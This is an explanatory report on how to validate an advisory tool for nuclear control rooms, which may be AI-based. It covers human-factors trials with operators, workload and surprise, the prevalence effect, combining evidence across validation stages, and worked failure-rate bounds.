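Students differ from operators in many ways, but most of these differences don't affect any particular conclusion, so it is more useful to write down the conclusion and look for a difference that could reverse it. The results from Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator include an example. When students moved from Rancor to the more complex simulator, their error rate rose by 77%, while the operators' rate fell slightly, by an amount well within chance. Someone who tested only students would have concluded that the more complex simulator causes more errors, which was not true of the operators.

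For the alarm-advice tool, suppose a student study concludes that the tool helps people choose the correct procedure. If the tool is wrong in a share w of episodes, correct advice raises the success rate by g points and wrong advice lowers it by h points, then

net benefit = (1 − w) × g − w × h.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of episodes. Students choose correctly 60% of the time without it, 90% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. On average, the tool raises their accuracy by 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 40 = 26.5 percentage points. Operators already choose correctly 95% of the time, and correct advice raises this only to 97%. If wrong advice lowers their accuracy by the same 40 points as it does for students, the average change is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 = −0.1 points, so the tool does operators slightly more harm than good.

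The relevant difference between students and operators is how well they perform without the tool. Testing more students would only make the figure of 26.5 more precise. The owner needs to know how often operators succeed without the tool and how far wrong advice misleads them. The tool stops being worthwhile once wrong advice lowers their performance by more than 38 points. The few available operator trials should therefore include episodes without the tool and a good number with wrong advice.

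Which differences between students and operators matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. If students can't read a label from the operator's chair, operators probably can't either, so a student study is enough to justify a larger font. But operators may miss advice in a corner of the screen that students find quickly, because years of work with the old alarm panel have taught them to look somewhere else. Having two or three operators try the screen could reveal this problem before the owner pays for a full study.

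## Do tests reproduce workload and surprise?

A test with experienced operators is still unrealistic if they know it is a test. A reactor operator may work for decades without a serious accident but can expect trouble within an hour in a simulator.

Operators who expect a fault look for it and recognise it sooner. A half-hour scenario hardly tests vigilance, the ability to keep watching while nothing happens, which matters a great deal five hours into a quiet shift. Workload may be too high because testers pack years of faults into an afternoon, or too low because the test leaves out routine interruptions such as phone calls about maintenance. Fatigue is usually absent because participants arrive rested and leave before they tire. People may also act more readily in a simulation because real actions, such as shutting down a reactor, can be expensive and have to be justified afterwards.

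Being rested and expecting faults makes operators look better in tests than they would at work, while an unusual number of faults can make them look worse. So no single correction factor can turn a test result into a prediction for an ordinary shift.

### Trained emergencies in unfamiliar forms

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in different circumstances.

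Casner and colleagues recorded 18 successes and no failures when experienced professionals faced the familiar versions. This puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 15%, but only for emergencies that look as they do in training. The pilots had more difficulty with the unfamiliar versions, which were both less expected and harder to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from surprise alone. Geven attributes the difficulty to ordinary drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms.

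Expectation can also lead operators to the wrong diagnosis. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality during take-off as an engine failure, though many other things can go wrong on a real runway. A test that uses only engine failures would reward this habit. Similarly, if every trial of the alarm-advice tool began with a pump trip, crews would soon start the pump-trip procedure before reading the advice.

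Surprise can impair the response even after a correct diagnosis. According to EASA, startled pilots may abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that occurs to them. In *Pathological Reactions*, Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) also discuss freezing and denial, and note that airline pilots responded inappropriately or too late in some recent accidents. Someone who freezes or refuses to believe an alarm may still know the procedure well, so a knowledge test would not reveal the problem.

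Training can reduce the effect. Landman (2018) found that pilots coped better with an unexpected situation if their simulator training had been unpredictable and varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so a study with only those tests would have missed the benefit. Evidence from stall recovery is weaker. *Negative transfer of training* compared two kinds of training and found few significant differences in performance, although one group felt less time pressure after training when they expected the stall. According to the study, simulator exercises in which pilots set the pace may differ too much from real stalls, which come as a surprise.

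### Why people miss rare events

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it can occur even when the person stays fully alert. It applies to people who search luggage for weapons or check an AI tool for errors.

Suppose operators judge each recommendation from the alarm-advice tool by how suspicious it looks, and reject it if the suspicion passes a threshold. On a numerical scale, correct advice scores 0 on average and wrong advice scores d. Both vary around their averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the advice is wrong, the threshold that produces the most correct decisions is

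threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d.

The share of wrong advice that operators accept is then Φ(threshold − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 3, which makes wrong advice fairly easy to recognise, the results are:

| Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

The operators have the same knowledge and attention in every row. They accept more wrong advice when the tool is nearly always right because most of the advice that looks suspicious is then correct. A study in which the tool was wrong half the time could therefore find that operators miss 7% of its errors, even though they would miss about half at work.

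Real operators don't calculate an ideal threshold, and they may consider a missed error much worse than a false alarm. If they considered it 99 times as bad, the ideal threshold at an error rate of 1% would match the one in the first row. Testers should therefore not apply these percentages directly to a plant. But they can expose two groups of operators to different error rates, such as one in two and one in ten, to see whether operators miss more errors when errors are rarer.

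### Looking for aircraft without a warning

Researchers can hide a study's purpose from pilots better in a flight test than in a simulator. For *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), ASSURE, a research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, studied how well pilots of small aircraft see other traffic. Seventy-eight pilots from a university flight school flew a set route in eye-tracking glasses and called out any aircraft they saw. They learned the true purpose of the flight only afterwards. A safety pilot sat beside each participant, and the other aircraft normally stayed 500 feet above or below.

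The pilots saw 55 of 60 fixed-wing aircraft, 33 of 79 helicopters and 22 of 50 drones. These figures don't measure how pilots behave on an ordinary flight, because 41 of the 78 pilots said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual. ASSURE attributes this mainly to the glasses and the researcher on board. One helicopter route had eight planned encounters in just over an hour, and after several of them some pilots tried to predict where the helicopter would appear next. Comparing each pilot's first encounter with the later ones would help show how much the repetition mattered.

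Pilots who reported paying more attention were no more likely to see the other aircraft. Their reports may have been inaccurate, or the extra attention may not have helped. Either way, asking participants whether they behaved normally isn't a reliable check.

ASSURE set out to study pilots with and without a warning, but reports only flights without one. Earlier work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory covered both. *Air-to-air visual acquisition performance with Pilot Warning Instruments (PWI)* (1977) drew on flight tests in which an instrument warned pilots of traffic. It treated sighting as a random process whose rate changes during the encounter. Andrews (1984) then used a model of this kind to predict that, in 80% to 90% of encounters, pilots with a TCAS alert would see an aircraft on a near-collision course in time. The prediction was below 40% for some cases, such as a small aircraft approaching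 head-on.

The difference between the 44% of drones that pilots saw without a warning and the 80% to 90% predicted with one does not measure the warning's effect, because the aircraft also differed in size, speed and direction, which matter a great deal. Without a warning, pilots saw the helicopter in eight of 11 encounters when it crossed from the left, but in only six of 24 when it approached head-on.

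A model makes a fairer comparison possible. ASSURE followed the method of Andrews (1991), in *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, in which the probability of seeing the other aircraft is

P = 1 − e^(−βQ).

Q measures the opportunity to see the aircraft, which grows with its apparent size and the time it stays in view, and shrinks in haze. β measures the pilot's attentiveness. If a warning doubled β and left Q unchanged, the chance of missing the aircraft would be squared. The table applies this assumption to the flight results.

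| Other aircraft | Seen without a warning | Predicted if attentiveness doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing | 92% | 99% |
| Drone | 44% | 69% |
| Helicopter | 42% | 66% |

The predictions are somewhat too high because they treat every encounter with the same kind of aircraft as equally difficult. They still show that the same increase in attention can add seven percentage points in one test and 25 in another. Expectation will therefore distort results most when the thing to notice is moderately hard to notice. ASSURE used its estimates of β in simulations of collision risk, so any extra alertness during the flights would also make the simulated pilots too alert.

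### How to measure workload

Testers cannot directly measure how hard someone is working, so they infer it from ratings, performance on a second task, or physical signs.

The best-known workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a trial, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. The index is quick and doesn't interrupt the work. But a single rating covers the whole trial, so 20 quiet minutes followed by one frantic minute may get the same score as 21 moderately busy ones. Ratings during the trial, such as those Olkiluoto's crews gave every 20 minutes, show more of this variation but can interrupt the work.

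A secondary task measures spare capacity. Participants might remember a series of numbers while doing their main job. If they start making mistakes with the numbers, the main job is probably taking up more of their attention. Researchers can also use a secondary task to raise the workload deliberately. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, with 34 engineers who met the German legal requirements for assisting driverless vehicles from a control centre.

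The participants dealt with three routine problems: a puddle that confused the vehicle, a parked car in its lane and a closed road. They did this without a second task, and then while listening to a digit every five seconds and saying whether it matched the previous digit (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version). The table gives averages over the three problems.

| Second task | Time to accept the request | Time to solve the problem | Workload (1–21) | Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) |
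|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 s | 43.5 s | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Easier | 6.2 s | 40.6 s | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Harder | 6.1 s | 47.4 s | 10.3 | 6.0 |

The harder version of the digit task added almost seven seconds to the time needed to solve a problem. Participants also felt busier and less aware of the situation with it, but they did not take longer to accept requests. They did the two versions in a balanced order, which makes the versions easier to compare. However, practice may have hidden part of the effect of adding a second task, because everyone first did the trials without one.

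Schrank and colleagues regard the workload they measured as a lower bound because the problems were routine and participants had become used to them. Participants also heard the digits but saw the traffic, so the two tasks competed less than two visual tasks would have. A new problem combined with a call from a worried passenger could be much harder.

This lower bound applies to busy periods. The vehicle's request always came after about 25 seconds of automated driving, so the experiment did not test long waits. Participants knew they would soon have something to do, and the digits kept them occupied until then. Their six or seven seconds are therefore a poor guide to how fast an operator would respond after two hours without a request.

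Quiet periods are also dangerous, because people with too little to do get bored and may turn to something else. In 2016, a train controller at Bad Aibling in Germany was playing a game on his phone when he should have been managing traffic. Two trains collided on a single-track line, and Schrank and colleagues report twelve deaths. A test that keeps operators constantly busy would not reveal this risk.

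Testers can also track the eyes, heart or brain, which gives them a continuous record without asking questions. But these signals have many possible causes. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and the heart beats faster under stress or after a walk across the room. Pupil size alone can't support both of the conclusions ASSURE drew from it. ASSURE interpreted pupils of around 2.5 to 3 millimetres in its more experienced pilots as a sign of good awareness. In pilots who relied heavily on landmarks, it interpreted pupils of about 3 millimetres as a sign of high mental load and stress.

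The equipment can also change the work. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue that intrusive body sensors disrupt controllers' normal work and add stress, while cameras raise privacy concerns. They asked retired controllers to rate their workload from 1 to 7 during 25-minute simulations, and tried to predict the ratings from the traffic. They note that controllers change their strategy as traffic builds, and that a few aircraft in a complicated conflict can be harder to manage than many on simple routes. The number of aircraft or alarms is therefore only a rough measure of workload.

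### People supervising automated drones

Even a good record of where someone looked doesn't show what they understood. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students supervised a simulated operation in which three semi-autonomous drones searched for threats to a convoy. Each student did one trial with an attention aid and one without it. The aid highlighted any important change that the student had not looked at within three seconds.

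Students performed better with the aid, although 88% of them did not notice its cues. Students who looked longer and more often at the important parts of the screen performed worse. They may have needed to look longer because they were struggling, so a tester who took long looks as a sign of good supervision would have been wrong.

Jei and colleagues also tried to reproduce the interruptions of a real command centre. Twice in each trial, they took the student away to do another demanding task. The student returned when the convoy reached a set point and had to make a decision. This tests how quickly people can catch up, but the return was a sign that something needed attention. At work, a supervisor may come back to an apparently normal screen and have to notice the problem unprompted.

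Both conditions included the interruptions, so the experiment measures the value of the aid, not the effect of a higher workload. It also did not vary how often the automation made mistakes. Testers of the alarm-advice tool would need to vary both workload and error rate. They could use four groups of operators, one for each combination of high or low workload and high or low error rate, which would show whether rare errors are especially easy to miss when operators are busy.

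### What realistic surprise costs

Several methods can make a test more like ordinary work, and each has its own cost.

| Method | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions, some at night | Boredom and fatigue | Many simulator hours for each fault |
| Rare errors among many normal episodes | Realistic expectations | Very few errors to analyse |
| One surprise per person or crew | An event that participants don't expect | Many participants, and secrecy between them |
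| Unannounced drills | The habits and distractions of a working shift | Disruption and possible danger |
| Records from real operation | Real consequences | Few serious events and no control over them |

Running 20 crews through a four-hour session with one fault takes 80 simulator hours, compared with ten for a half-hour scenario. The fault should come at an unpredictable time, and some sessions should have no fault, or crews will learn to wait for it.

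Testing with realistic error rates takes even more time. If the alarm-advice tool is wrong once in a hundred episodes, testers need about 4,000 episodes to observe 40 responses to wrong advice. At half an hour each, that is 2,000 hours. An error rate of one in ten would reduce this to 200 hours, but operators would probably become more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work.

Using a single surprise per participant avoids most of those hours but requires many more people. If each participant can be truly surprised only once, 40 participants provide 40 observations, however many other trials they complete. If four of them fail to respond in time, the observed failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. Even if none failed, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 7%.

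Comparing two displays is harder still, because each group has only 20 people. If the true failure rates were 30% with the old display and 10% with the new one, a standard test would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 62 people in each group.

The sample shrinks further if the participants work in crews. Forty operators make 13 crews of three, so they provide only 13 independent surprises. The Finnish unit with 30 operators could form ten crews. If all ten passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 26%.

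Testers can learn more from each surprise by measuring response times as well as passes and failures. Each crew could face one unexpected fault and, later, an announced fault of similar difficulty. If the differences between the two times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, testers could estimate the average difference to within about 18 seconds with 13 crews. They could then judge whether the results of their announced trials leave enough margin for this difference. Part of the difference could come from practice on the first fault, and it may also vary from one fault to another.

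The surprise should come early, before other trials teach the crew what to expect. Crews also have to keep it secret, as those at Olkiluoto promised to do. Testers need an ethical procedure for withholding information from participants. ASSURE, for example, told its pilots the real purpose after the flight and asked for their consent to use the data.

Unannounced drills come closest to a normal shift, and Casner recommends occasionally surprising pilots in training. In a working control room, however, a false alarm could distract the crew from a real fault or lead an operator to shut down a healthy plant. Crews who have had many drills may also assume that a real alarm is another drill. It would be safer to call a crew to the training simulator without notice and have it take over a shift already in progress. The crew would know it was in a simulator, but not whether or when a fault would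 occur.

Records from real operation avoid this problem, but they are most useful for minor events that happen often. The alarm-advice tool's owner could record how long operators take to respond to routine alarms after quiet and busy periods, at different times of night, and compare them with the simulator results. If operators respond to a routine alarm in 8 seconds in the simulator but take 30 seconds at four in the morning in real operation, the owner should not rely on the simulator's times for emergencies either.

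## Can results from different layers be combined?

The owner of the alarm-advice tool may end up with thousands of simulated alarm episodes, several hundred tests of the real code and a hundred trials with operators. Someone has to combine these results so that the regulator can decide whether the plant may use the tool. Specialists disagree about how far the results can be combined.

### Pooling data across stages

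The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report on multi-stage validation recommends combining the conclusions of each stage. Its task group originally expected teams to add up or compare data from different stages, but twelve outside experts who reviewed the draft questioned whether anyone could combine data across stages in a technically sound way. After discussing the draft with them at a workshop, the group agreed that pooling raw data was unlikely to be meaningful and changed "data" to "results" in its definition.

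Suppose operators took 15 seconds on average to diagnose a pump trip from printed screens, and 45 seconds in a full simulator where they also had to answer the phone. An overall average of 30 seconds would describe neither situation, and the designers may have changed the screens between tests. But the conclusions can still support each other. If operators picked the right display in both tests, the owner has more reason to trust it than either test provides alone.

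Ratings are even harder to pool. Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech pointed out in a paper for the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 workshop that performance data often contain experts' judgements, which the analyst may not know about. These can depend on the kind of event and the expert's attitude to risk, so a four out of five from a cautious instructor in one stage may mean something different from a four in the next.

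Sweden's nuclear regulator told the same workshop that it was exploring a more ambitious approach called structural equation modelling. This method fits a set of linked equations to many measurements, for example to estimate how workload affects situation awareness and how both affect performance. The regulator's example came from air combat, with 1,232 records from 308 simulated engagements. Control-room validations are much smaller. The one for the South Korean reactors Shin Hanul 1 and 2 had three crews and seven scenarios, or 21 trials. The air combat example also used only simulated engagements, so it doesn't show that the method can pool data from different layers.

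The experts' objection to averaging doesn't rule out multiplying probabilities. If a simulation estimates how often the advice is wrong and a crew study estimates how often operators miss wrong advice, the product estimates how often the advice is wrong and the operators miss it. But the crew study has to use the kinds of errors the tool makes. If most of the tool's wrong diagnoses are subtle and the testers showed crews only obvious ones, the study's miss rate is the wrong number to use.

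### The Systems Usability Case

A safety case is a structured argument that links safety claims to the evidence for them. Boring and Lau suggest using one to combine operator studies, expert checks against design standards and the advice that experienced users give designers. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017) argues that a series of early evaluations gives such a case more complete evidence than a single final test.

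 The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes one version, the Systems Usability Case, which Hanna Koskinen and others published in 2017.

Before testing begins, the validation team divides a high-level goal into sub-goals, each with an acceptance criterion. In one of the Agency's examples, operators who can't use the main control room must still be able to bring the plant to a safe state with the shutdown procedure. The criterion is that the water leaving the core falls below 140°C, and the test scenario could be a fire that forces the crew out. The team may add or remove sub-goals as the design changes.

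After the tests, the team works back from the results to the goal. An item of evidence describes what operators did in a particular situation, and it counts for or against the design depending on whether they met the criterion. An argument explains why the evidence supports or undermines a claim, and each claim corresponds to a sub-goal. For the alarm-advice tool, one part of the case might look like this:

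| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Operators can use the tool safely in all plant conditions |
| Sub-goal | Operators can tell when the tool is using old data |
| Acceptance criterion | Every crew notices a frozen reading within 60 seconds |
| Evidence for | The screen showed a warning in 48 of 50 software tests, and five of six crews noticed it in time |
| Evidence against | The warning was missing in two software tests, both after a restart, and one crew took 90 seconds to notice it |
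| Argument | The developers fixed the restart fault, and the warning appeared in 50 new tests. The slow crew was on the phone, which will also happen in the plant |
| Claim | The tool doesn't yet meet the sub-goal, because busy operators may notice old data too late |

The two missing warnings stay on record after the fix, so a regulator can see what went wrong and check whether the new tests were adequate. Averaging all 100 software tests would give a 98% success rate, which describes neither the old version nor the new one.

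Evidence accumulates during a project, so the owner and regulator need to agree early on what the case will contain. VTT, a Finnish research centre, says they should agree on a safety plan at the start. It cites a task force on safety-critical systems that defines a safety demonstration in similar terms to a case, as arguments and evidence that support a chosen set of claims.

*Systems usability case in stepwise control room validation* (2021) applies the method to real validation data and reports that it made the work more systematic and the reasoning easier to follow. *Application of Systems Usability Case in an Integrated System Validation* (2023) uses it for the modernised control room at Finland's Loviisa plant, where the team had to decide whether the problems it found were serious enough to reject a claim. A trial by an unconnected team would be useful, because the favourable 2021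 assessment came from the method's developers and Koskinen was also one of the twelve experts who reviewed the Agency's draft.

### An argument or a calculation?

A safety case can include evidence that is hard to express as a number, such as an operator's explanation of why a display was confusing. Critics can also see which step of the argument to challenge. But there is no rule for how much evidence a claim needs. Six clean trials and 600 can both be listed as "evidence for" a claim, and a team under pressure to finish may write a persuasive argument from only six.

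A numerical risk model makes the difference between six and 600 trials obvious. It also forces analysts to state their assumptions and shows which matter most. However, it leaves out anything that isn't in the equation. If operators watch the alarm-advice tool so closely that they neglect another part of the plant, a calculation of how often they choose the right procedure won't include the harm.

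Boring and Lau acknowledge that evaluation methods may not always give regulators results as conclusive as they need. A calculation can show how inconclusive the results are, but it can't make them more conclusive. The owner should probably include the calculation in the safety case as one item of evidence, with arguments to support each number in it.

### A worked example

Suppose a failure means that the operator doesn't start the correct procedure in time. For each alarm episode,

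P(failure) = P(wrong advice) × P(operator misses it) + P(right advice) × P(operator still fails).

The following results are invented:

| Quantity | Evidence | Estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 2% in simulation, plus 1% from integration faults found in software tests | 3% | Treated as known |
| Operator misses wrong advice | 10 of 40 trials | 25% | 39% |
| Operator fails despite right advice | 0 of 60 trials | 0% | 4.9% |

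The best estimate of the failure rate is

0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.75%.

With the upper bounds, it becomes

0.03 × 0.39 + 0.97 × 0.049 = 5.9%.

About four-fifths of the upper figure comes from the 60 trials in which nobody failed. Sixty trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of almost 5%, and the tool gives right advice in nearly every episode. More simulation would therefore barely help. If it lowered the estimated rate of wrong advice from 3% of episodes to 2%, the upper figure would fall by less than half a percentage point. Even if the tool were never wrong, the upper figure would still be 4.9%.

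The 5.9% bound has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, not 95%, because each of the two bounds behind it has up to a 5% chance of being too low. However, both true rates are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at the same time. A joint calculation that starts by treating all values of each rate as equally likely gives a 95% upper figure of just under 5.5%.

These few trials are enough to show that the tool misses the owner's original target of one failure in 10,000 episodes, though they can't show that it is safe. The best estimate of the failure rate is 75 times the target. Even with the lower 95% bound on the miss rate, about 14%, the failure rate would be 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.42%, or 42 times the target. More trials are unlikely to bring the estimate down to the target. The owner would have to make wrong advice much rarer or easier to notice, or show that operators do worse without the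 tool and argue for a different target.

### When the tool and the operator fail together

The calculation uses an average miss rate, which can understate the risk just as average response rates did for TCAS pilots.

Suppose the testers ran half of the 40 wrong-advice trials under high workload and half under low workload. Operators missed the error in nine of the 20 busy trials and one of the 20 quiet ones. The overall miss rate is still 25%, but it gives the two workloads equal weight. If 90% of the tool's errors in the plant occur under high workload, because many alarms arrive together, the relevant miss rate is

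0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 41%.

The estimated failure rate then rises from 0.75% to 0.03 × 0.41 = 1.2%.

Reliability engineers have long faced this problem with backup equipment. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes models that explain joint failures by letting each component's failure probability vary between operating environments. For example, two pumps might fail independently on any given day but both fail more often in hot weather. Over a year, they would fail together at a higher rate than the product of their average failure rates.

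A person and an advisory tool can have the same weakness. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) assess failure probabilities for people who use a computer to help them look for cancer on X-ray films. They treat the person and the computer as one system, in which redundancy and diversity are often important. If a faint tumour is hard for both to detect, a computer as second reader adds little protection for that patient.

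The tool can also cause the operator to fail. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses over-reliance on automation, in which an operator may fail to react because the computer gave no alarm. The owner therefore can't take the operator's miss rate from a study of operators working without the tool, and the testers need to measure it in episodes where the tool is wrong or silent.

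To find such links, the teams have to record the same conditions in each layer. If the simulation doesn't record workload, they can't calculate how many of the tool's errors occur in busy periods. They also need to count how many of the 60 trials with correct advice took place in busy periods. If only 20 did, the upper bound on the failure rate in busy periods is about 14%, compared with 4.9% for all 60 trials.

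### Repeated trials by the same people

The 4.9% bound also assumes 60 independent trials, and six trials each by ten operators contain less information than that. A common correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials count as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30. The bound rises to 9.5%, and the upper figure for the whole system from 5.9% to about 10%.

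| Assumed correlation | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on failures with right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The trials can't show which row is right. Nobody failed, so there are no differences in failure rate between people from which to estimate the correlation. Testers could estimate it from how much response times vary between people, or from an earlier study that included some failures, but neither is certain to give the right value for this tool. They should therefore report the bound for several plausible correlations.

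This problem is common in nuclear validation because crews are scarce. Lau notes that they are also seldom a random sample. In the Shin Hanul validation, three crews each spent a week on the same seven scenarios. If all 21 trials had been successful and independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13%. With a correlation of 0.2 within each crew, it would be about 27%. Large data sets can have the same weakness. Only 37 pilots produced the 1,232 air combat records, an average of 33 each.

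### When a change makes earlier results unusable

Results also lose value when the system changes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls a design under development a likely "moving target" for validation. A change to the software, training or procedures makes an earlier result unusable if it could alter what that result measured and nobody can show that the difference is unimportant. Some results usually survive:

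| Change | Results that may still hold | Results to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Developers correct a unit error | Operators' responses to the kinds of advice they saw | How often the advice is wrong |
| Designers reword a warning | How often the advice is wrong | How often operators miss wrong advice |
| The plant revises its pump-trip procedure | Delays and connection faults | Whether the tool recommends the right steps, and how crews carry them out |
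| Operators receive training on the tool's errors | Tests of the software alone | How often operators miss wrong advice or reject right advice |

The Agency allows three responses to a change. The owner can show that performance is insensitive to it, show that earlier tests already cover it, or test again.

To show that the update does not change the crew results, engineers might run 3,000 recorded alarm episodes through the old and new code. If the screens match in content and timing every time, and the recordings represent the plant's alarms, the upper bound on the share of episodes the update affects is about 0.1%, so the crew results can stand. Comparing only the recommendations would not be enough, because the update might have changed their wording or delayed them.

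Earlier tests cover a change if they included conditions at least as demanding as the new ones. For example, if crews succeeded when the advice took ten seconds to appear, they will probably succeed when it takes six. Testers can plan for changes by including longer delays and more difficult errors than they expect. But they need to know which conditions are more demanding, and with human operators this is not always obvious.

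Suppose operators missed 25% of wrong advice in earlier crew trials, and an update then reduces wrong advice from 3% of episodes to 1%. Operators tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the 25% figure may no longer hold. If it does, the failure rate from wrong advice falls from 0.75% to 0.25%. If operators now miss more than 75%, the failure rate rises. The owner can't tell from the earlier trials which will happen, and would need new trials with operators who have grown used to the more accurate version.

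After a design change, it is sometimes enough to repeat only some of the tests. If the designers reword one warning, a few crews could work through the scenarios in which it appears. The final test with the complete control room could then include one of those scenarios to check that the new wording doesn't cause problems elsewhere.

### AI models that change often

Frequent updates make results from different layers harder to combine. If the alarm-advice tool relies on an AI model that its supplier updates every month, a crew study that takes three months to arrange will describe a version the plant no longer uses.

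The overall error rate is a poor guide to whether an update matters. Suppose the old and new models are each wrong in 30 of 1,000 test episodes, but 20 of the new model's errors are in episodes that the old one got right. Operators may have learned to distrust the old model's advice about level sensors, but not to distrust advice about valves, where the new model makes errors. Engineers should therefore compare the models episode by episode. If a model can give different answers to the same input, they should also run each episode several times.

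The plant could practically stay on a fixed version of the model and treat every update as a proposed design change. Engineers would first run the new model on a standard set of episodes, and on others that the supplier has not seen, in case the supplier has tuned the model to the standard set. They would then check whether its errors, delays and wording stay within the range that crews have already faced. If so, the owner could keep relying on the existing crew results for a limited time. Otherwise, crews would have to try the new cases before the plant installs the update.

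That range is hard to define for free text. A new model might make the same wrong diagnosis but explain it more convincingly, and operators might then accept it more often. Restricting the model to a fixed set of diagnoses and messages would make its updates much easier to check. But operators would lose the explanations, so this is worth doing only if they perform well without them.

### Choosing the next test

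The uncertainties that remain after each stage can help determine which test to run next. In the worked example, the owner can estimate how far each possible test would reduce the upper figure of 5.9%. The table assumes that trials are independent and that new results will match those so far.

| Next test | Expected result | New upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| One million more simulated episodes | Advice is still wrong in 3% | 5.9% |
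| 60 more trials with wrong advice | 15 more misses | 5.7% |
| 60 more trials with right advice | No failures | 3.6% |

Trials with right advice are the best choice for lowering this figure, especially if they use new operators. With a within-person correlation of 0.2, 60 more clean trials would lower the 9.5% bound on failures with right advice to 7.7% if they came from the same ten operators, and to 4.9% if they came from ten new ones.

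The best test can change with the decision. Suppose the regulator would accept an upper figure of 1%. No number of trials with right advice would be enough, because wrong advice alone contributes 0.03 × 0.39 = 1.2%. The owner would need a better estimate of the miss rate or a more accurate tool. If operators' miss rate stayed the same, fixing the integration faults would reduce the contribution from wrong advice to about 0.8%. Bringing the total below 1% would still take about 1,300 independent, error-free trials with right advice.

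If the owner is still deciding how to redesign the screen, a few more busy trials with wrong advice may be more useful than any of these, because a test that reduces uncertainty is worth running only if it could change a decision. The trials would hardly change the upper figure, but they could show why operators missed nine errors out of 20.

### When layers disagree

Suppose a simulation assumes that operators miss 10% of wrong advice, but real operators in a study missed 10 of 40 cases. If the true rate were 10%, a result at least that bad would occur in only about one in 200 such studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It would be a mistake to average the measured rate with the simulation's rate, which is an assumption.

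The analyst should check whether both layers measured the same thing under similar conditions. The simulation may count a miss only if the operator starts the wrong procedure, while the crew study also counts operators who were too slow. The crews may also have faced harder errors or a higher workload than the simulation assumed. If the definitions and conditions match, the analyst should replace the model's 10% with the measured rate and run the simulation again, since scenarios that looked harmless may now end badly.

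The layer that contains the real component generally provides better evidence about that component, but only in the conditions it covered. For example, if the crews knew that the advice would be wrong in many trials, the plant's true miss rate could be higher than the 25% measured with real participants, even though that result was already worse than the simulation's.

If nobody can explain the difference, the owner should use the less favourable result for the safety decision and investigate the disagreement in the next test. The owner should also keep both results in the safety case so that if, for example, someone later finds that the crew study used an outdated screen, the regulator can see which conclusions depended on that study.
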